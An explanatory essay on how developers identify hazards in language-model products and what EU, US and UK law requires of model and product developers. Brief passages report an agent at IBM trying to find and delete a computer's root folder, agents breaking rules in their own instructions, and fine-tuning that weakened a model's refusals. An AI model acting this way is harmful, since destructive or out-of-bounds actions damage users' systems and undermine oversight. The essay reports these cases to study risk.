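Financial authorities have observed some of the conditions for this problem. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of responding firms already used some form of AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17% in 2022, and the three most frequently named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those named. However, the survey covered all kinds of AI, and large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots made up only 17% of uses. The survey shows that firms depend on a fairly small group of suppliers, but not whether their systems make the same errors.

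In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, warned that dependence on a few suppliers and widespread use of the same models and data could increase correlations in trading, lending and pricing. The European Central Bank had raised similar concerns in May 2024. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a shared weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. These are arguments about what could happen, supported by experience of herding in markets, not reports of a crash caused by a language model.

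The Financial Stability Board found in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked comparable data. At present, a fund sees its own trades, a supervisor may know the names of the fund's suppliers, and the model developer sees at most the requests sent to the model. A supervisor could learn more by giving the same hundred filings to several firms' systems and comparing which filings each system misreads.

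## How developers look for hazards, and what the law requires of them

Safety engineers have good methods for finding hazards, but Hong and colleagues note that developers of AI products seldom use them. Interviews with developers help explain why, and show which gaps in their practice the law has to fill.

### What developers do now

Companies often have some kind of review but no settled method for it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Four of the companies had formal ethics reviews. Reviewers typically began by listing possible harms, reading about similar technologies and imagining best and worst cases. Their methods and vocabulary differed from project to project. One product manager said sociologists think in terms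 of harm and engineers in terms of failure.

The researchers then explained FMEA, using the example of a car tyre, and STPA, using a surgical technique, spending about five minutes on each. Participants liked the structure of both methods but doubted that either would work on a system, such as a large language model, that has many applications or no defined one. One thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to do such analyses. None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering, so these are first impressions. They are useful evidence about why companies don't adopt the methods, but not about how many hazards the methods would find.

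Developers seem to overlook hazards even when they think they should look for them. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 academic computing researchers in North America, nine of whom had released a system to the public. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Eighteen had already seen such consequences from their own work. One released a demonstration, expecting few people to try it, and received more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. Several relied on their university's ethics board to warn them, although US rules bar those boards from considering effects on society at large. Academics and companies face different pressures, so the study is only indirect evidence about firms that build products for hospitals or banks.

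Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of agents from different product teams at IBM. Each ranked five risks to their own product, then drew a diagram of the causes, consequences and controls for one risk. The developers were most alert to risks that would stop the product from working or selling. Nineteen raised inaccurate output and 16 raised actions that nobody could explain or trace. They paid less attention to more distant effects, such as lost jobs.

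Eight of the 35 developers worried that an agent might break the rules in its own instructions. One said "the constraints are not really constraints". The company's cybersecurity team caught another developer's agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains every other folder on a computer. This resembled the Replit accident, except that someone noticed in time. All 35 had already worked on such risks and came from a single large company with an AI ethics board, so the average developer may well do less about them.

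Developers who reuse other people's models seem to worry most about hazards they can examine. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 such developers, surveyed 86 practitioners and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database.

| Concern | Survey respondents who called it very or extremely important | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
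| Content of fine-tuning data | 97% | 7.6% |
| Content of the original training data | 96% | 0.5% |
| Reliability of the model | 87% | 50.3% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use, including overreliance | 81% | 30.9% |

Unintended use had the lowest average rating of all the concerns, but it played a part in almost a third of the incidents. This mismatch is smaller than it looks because 81% is still a large majority. The incident figures also share a bias common to public reports, which rarely reveal flaws in training data. Some of the incidents involve self-driving cars and other AI rather than language models.

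More worryingly, few interviewees began a project by studying what could go wrong, and some tested a model by asking it a handful of random questions. One admitted that he ended up testing for problems he had already seen rather than ones he didn't expect.

### A tool that prompts developers to imagine harms

Software could prompt developers to think of hazards if they don't do so on their own. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that works alongside the window where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It searches the AI Incident Database for news reports similar to those instructions. A language model then suggests possible uses, the people each use could affect, and how it could harm them. The developer can edit the suggestions and add to them.

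The researchers tested Farsight on 42 Google employees with experience writing instructions for language models. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then practised on a different product, a classifier of toxic text, using one of three aids. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 used a simpler version of it, and 14 used a document that combined two existing guides. Finally, everyone listed the possible harms of an article summariser, again without help.

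People listed an average of 2.42 more harms after using Farsight than before. Those who used the simpler version listed 3.00 more, and those who used the document listed 0.14 fewer. The researchers suspect that the document tired some people out.

A longer list of harms isn't necessarily a better one. Seven raters, four of whom also wrote the study, judged how likely and how severe each harm was without knowing which aid the person had used. The average ratings did not change significantly, but the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ratings this noisy can't establish whether the extra harms were as important as the original ones. The study also tested people within the same session, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

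The change in how people searched for hazards is more encouraging. At first, most participants started by considering how the model could fail, such as by writing a wrong summary. After using Farsight, more started by considering who would use the product and for what. Participants most often said the hardest part of the exercise was imagining these uses. For instance, the tool suggested that an employer might use the toxicity classifier to screen job applicants, a use few participants had expected.

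*RiskLens* (2026) describes two other tools. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles, and ExploreGen generates possible uses and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI law.

### Three obstacles that need different remedies

**Lack of field knowledge.** A programmer may not know what matters in a bank or on a hospital ward. One of the IBM developers pointed out that a filter for sensitive data should not hide transaction numbers from banking customers, who may need them. A product manager told Rismani and colleagues that the people with the right expertise are usually not on the team, and that finding them and explaining the project takes time and money. Many developers also lack safety expertise. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 86% agreed that unfamiliar terms and techniques for preventing failures were a challenge.

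Some developers lack the time or incentive to look for hazards. An ethics analyst told Rismani and colleagues that this work brings in no revenue and can delay a launch. A research manager described having a month to write a set of difficult test questions. At IBM, 22 of the 35 developers mentioned the engineering cost of controls, 10 mentioned competing business priorities and 9 mentioned time pressure. Twelve said controls made the agent less useful. But 11 gave a risk higher priority because of the legal or financial consequences of breaking a rule, which suggests that legal duties affect what developers look for.

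**Lack of information about the model or its use.** Poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied as the biggest challenges in the survey by Gao and colleagues. The makers of models on the website Hugging Face describe them in documents called model cards. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined 64,116 cards that had a section on risks and found that about 85% of those sections contained no substantive information about risk. In an earlier set of 4,546 cards, from 2022 or before, the share was 8%. The number of informative cards more than doubled between the two sets, from about 4,200 to 9,700, but the number of uninformative ones grew by tens of thousands.

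Information about how the models are used is also scarce. Collecting users' feedback on failures was the least common precaution in the survey, and about 13% of respondents never did it.

Removing one obstacle may leave the others in place. A doctor who joins the team can explain which omissions are dangerous, but doesn't know how the model was trained. With more time, the team can run its own tests, which can partly make up for missing information. But those tests can't reveal what was in the training data, or that the model developer plans to change the model next month.

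### What the two developers would have to tell each other

The model developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the downstream developer knows the product's users, documents and procedures. The 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), who included designers and marketing professionals as well as engineers, worked downstream. They wrote instructions for existing models and built products around them, without changing the models' design, and had to judge performance in their own setting.

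Suppose a software company builds a tool that summarises client files for a wealth manager. One hazard is a summary that leaves out the bonds a client has pledged for a loan. The model developer has found that its model drops 1 fact in 1,000 from files of ordinary length but 1 in 50 from very long ones. The software company knows that 10% of the client files are very long. It also knows that rich clients have both the longest files and the most loans, so half of all pledges are in those files. (All these figures are invented.)

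With only the share of long files, the model developer would estimate an average omission rate of

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029,

or about 1 fact in 345. But for pledges the rate is

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0105,

or about 1 in 95. The hazard is more than three times as common as the average suggests. The software company couldn't have calculated this without the test results, and the model developer couldn't have calculated it without knowing which clients have loans.

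So the model developer would have to tell the software company how omissions vary with length, how it measured them, and when an update might change the figures. It would need to know from the software company how long the files are, where pledges appear in them, and why a missing pledge matters more than a missing postcode. Ideally, the software company would also supply realistic files for testing.

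Both have reasons not to share what they have, since test results may help competitors and client files are confidential. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that financial rules restrict how firms may use such information and whom they may share it with. The software company could send invented files with the same structure, which would protect clients but might leave out whatever makes the real ones difficult.

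### The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on the "provider". This is the organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. In the example, the wealth manager is a deployer, the software company is the provider of a system, and the model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model.

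The duty to identify hazards is strictest for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or sorting emergency patients by urgency. They also include AI in products that need an independent check under existing EU safety law. Under the Act as adopted, this second group included many medical devices. Annex III does not list investment research or writing code, so the provider of a system that only does such work will usually have no duty under the Act to analyse its hazards, even if a mistake could do great damage.

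Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. They must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and use data collected after release to look for other risks. Identifying "risks", in the Act's terms, covers what safety engineers call hazard identification.

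Intended purpose means the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and statements, including the context and conditions of use. Reasonably foreseeable misuse means much the same as in Guide 51, but also covers misuse that results from interaction with other systems. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. For example, if doctors approve drafts without reading them, the provider must address this as far as a better screen or clearer instructions would help.

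Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied to new models since August 2025. They must give downstream providers documentation that gives them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the maximum size of its input, and the kind and origin of its training data. The software company should therefore learn how long a file the model accepts, but Annex XII doesn't list test results, so it doesn't expressly entitle the company to the figures on dropped facts. The company could argue that these figures are part of the model's "limitations". Providers of open-source models are mostly exempt from this duty.

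The most capable models also fall under rules on systemic risk, meaning large-scale effects on public health, safety or society. Their providers must test them and assess and reduce these risks. A summary that omits a pledge is unlikely to count as a systemic risk unless the same fault affects a great many firms.

A company can become a provider by changing something that another company made:

| What the company does | Its position under the Act |
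|---|---|
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market | Provider of that high-risk system |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | Provider of the modified system |
| Turns a general chatbot into a tool for sorting emergency patients | Provider of a high-risk system |
| Fine-tunes a general-purpose model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original | Provider of a general-purpose model, with duties limited to the modification |

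The one-third threshold comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, and ordinary fine-tuning is far below it. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 10,000 letters of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, over 500,000 times as much. Yet Alssum and colleagues badly weakened a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on a few thousand harmless examples. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how far fine-tuning has changed a model's hazards. The hospital's supplier may still have duties as the provider of a high-risk system, and would then have to look for such changes itself.

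When a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly stated that its system may not be turned into a high-risk one. A cautious lawyer might well add such a statement, which would leave the new provider with full responsibility and less information. Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with their suppliers about the information and technical access they need. These agreements are probably the best place to ask for test results.

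Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, for AI in products already under EU safety law.

### Medical device rules

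The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already applies, and it more directly requires manufacturers to "identify and analyse the known and foreseeable hazards" of each device. They must then evaluate the risks during both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Software counts as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. According to the regulation's introduction, general-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in healthcare.

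A general chatbot can therefore remain outside the regulation even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. A small company that sells the same model to help diagnose skin conditions must carry out the full analysis. Its product would normally also need an independent assessment, because the regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class. Sales material counts as evidence of a product's purpose, as it does under the AI Act, so a disclaimer in the terms of use won't help much if an advertisement promises a diagnosis.

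American law also depends on intended use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer this from the maker's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. OpenAI's disclaimer for its consumer health product is therefore relevant but not conclusive evidence. Companies whose software counts as a medical device must follow the FDA's quality rules, which since February 2026 have incorporated an international standard that calls for risk management.

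A 2016 US law also excludes some software that supports health professionals' decisions. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. OpenAI's hospital product displays its sources, which would help it meet the second condition.

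This condition requires that doctors be able to check the advice, not that they actually do so. In the Pakistani trial, physicians were free to check the advice, but errors in it still lowered their scores. The exclusion also doesn't cover software for patients, so the maker of a consumer chatbot has an especially strong reason to deny any intention to diagnose.

Both systems give a company some control over whether the duty applies to it. This is reasonable for makers of kettles or spreadsheets, who shouldn't have to study every medical use of their products, but it works less well when a developer can see from its own usage data that health is one of the main things people ask about.

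### Financial supervisors' guidance

Financial rules mostly regulate what a firm does, whatever technology it uses. Gehrmann and colleagues explain that US investment advisers must serve their clients' best interests. Advisers' marketing must not mislead, or omit facts in a way that changes the meaning. An adviser whose brochure omits a fund's main risk has therefore broken the rules, whether a person or a language model wrote the brochure. In June 2024, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, reminded its members that its existing rules apply to generative AI.

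Guidance written specifically for models applies less clearly to language models. In 2011, US banking supervisors set out how banks should test and monitor their models, including those they buy. They defined a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", which fits a credit score more obviously than a drafted credit memo. In April 2026, the supervisors replaced this guidance with a new version, which is the most detailed official account of how to test a bank's models but excludes generative and agentic AI, including the agents that banks are now buying. Banks must still manage the risks of these systems as part of running a safe and sound business.

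In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for managing model risk took effect in May 2024. Their definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so they can cover a language model that drafts text. They apply formally to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Those banks have to keep a list of their models, assess how much each one matters, and have their models tested by people who did not build them.

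The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, relies on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. Under its Consumer Duty, firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A bank can hardly do this without working out what harm its chatbot could cause, so the rule in effect requires it to identify hazards, though it doesn't prescribe a method. Because the rule protects retail customers, it gives much less help to a fund manager who buys faulty research.

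In both countries the duty falls on the regulated firm. Gehrmann and colleagues note that financial regulators have historically not supervised technology vendors directly, though this is changing. A bank may therefore be responsible for a model whose developer the bank's regulator has never supervised.

### Who should have the duty?

The first argument for having the model developer look for hazards is that it has specialists, large sets of tests and access to the model's weights. Many downstream developers have none of these. A repair by the model developer can also help every customer. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 83% agreed that a shortage of staff made failures harder to deal with, and some of the people they interviewed simply trusted a well-known company's model. If thousands of small firms each have to search for the same faults, most will do it badly, and all of them will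 have to pay for the work.

The argument for holding the downstream developer responsible is that it chose the use. It can talk to the advisers or doctors, see the real documents, and decide not to build the product. A model developer responsible for every use might forbid medical and financial uses, or publish warnings too general for anyone to act on. Some hazards also arise only when someone chooses a setting, as when a software vendor's chatbot recommends a fund.

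People tend to assume a hazard is someone else's job, which is a problem for supporters of either view. Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their role. One team had to work around a security flaw in a tool it depended on because the tool's makers did not consider the flaw a priority. This problem will probably be harder for two companies with separate lawyers and trade secrets than it was for these colleagues at one company.

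It would be sensible to divide the work according to what each party can find out. The model developer would measure general failures, such as omitted facts, and share the results. Whoever declares a use would identify the hazards specific to that use and report problems back to the developer. The EU AI Act comes fairly close to this arrangement for high-risk systems, although the minimum documentation it requires doesn't include the most important test results.

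This division doesn't work when someone asks a general chatbot about chest pain or a pension. No downstream developer has studied the setting, and no bank or hospital stands between the model and the user. If the law places the duty only on the party that declares a specialised use, nobody has it in this case. Only the model developer could take it on, and it also has usage data showing which questions people ask.
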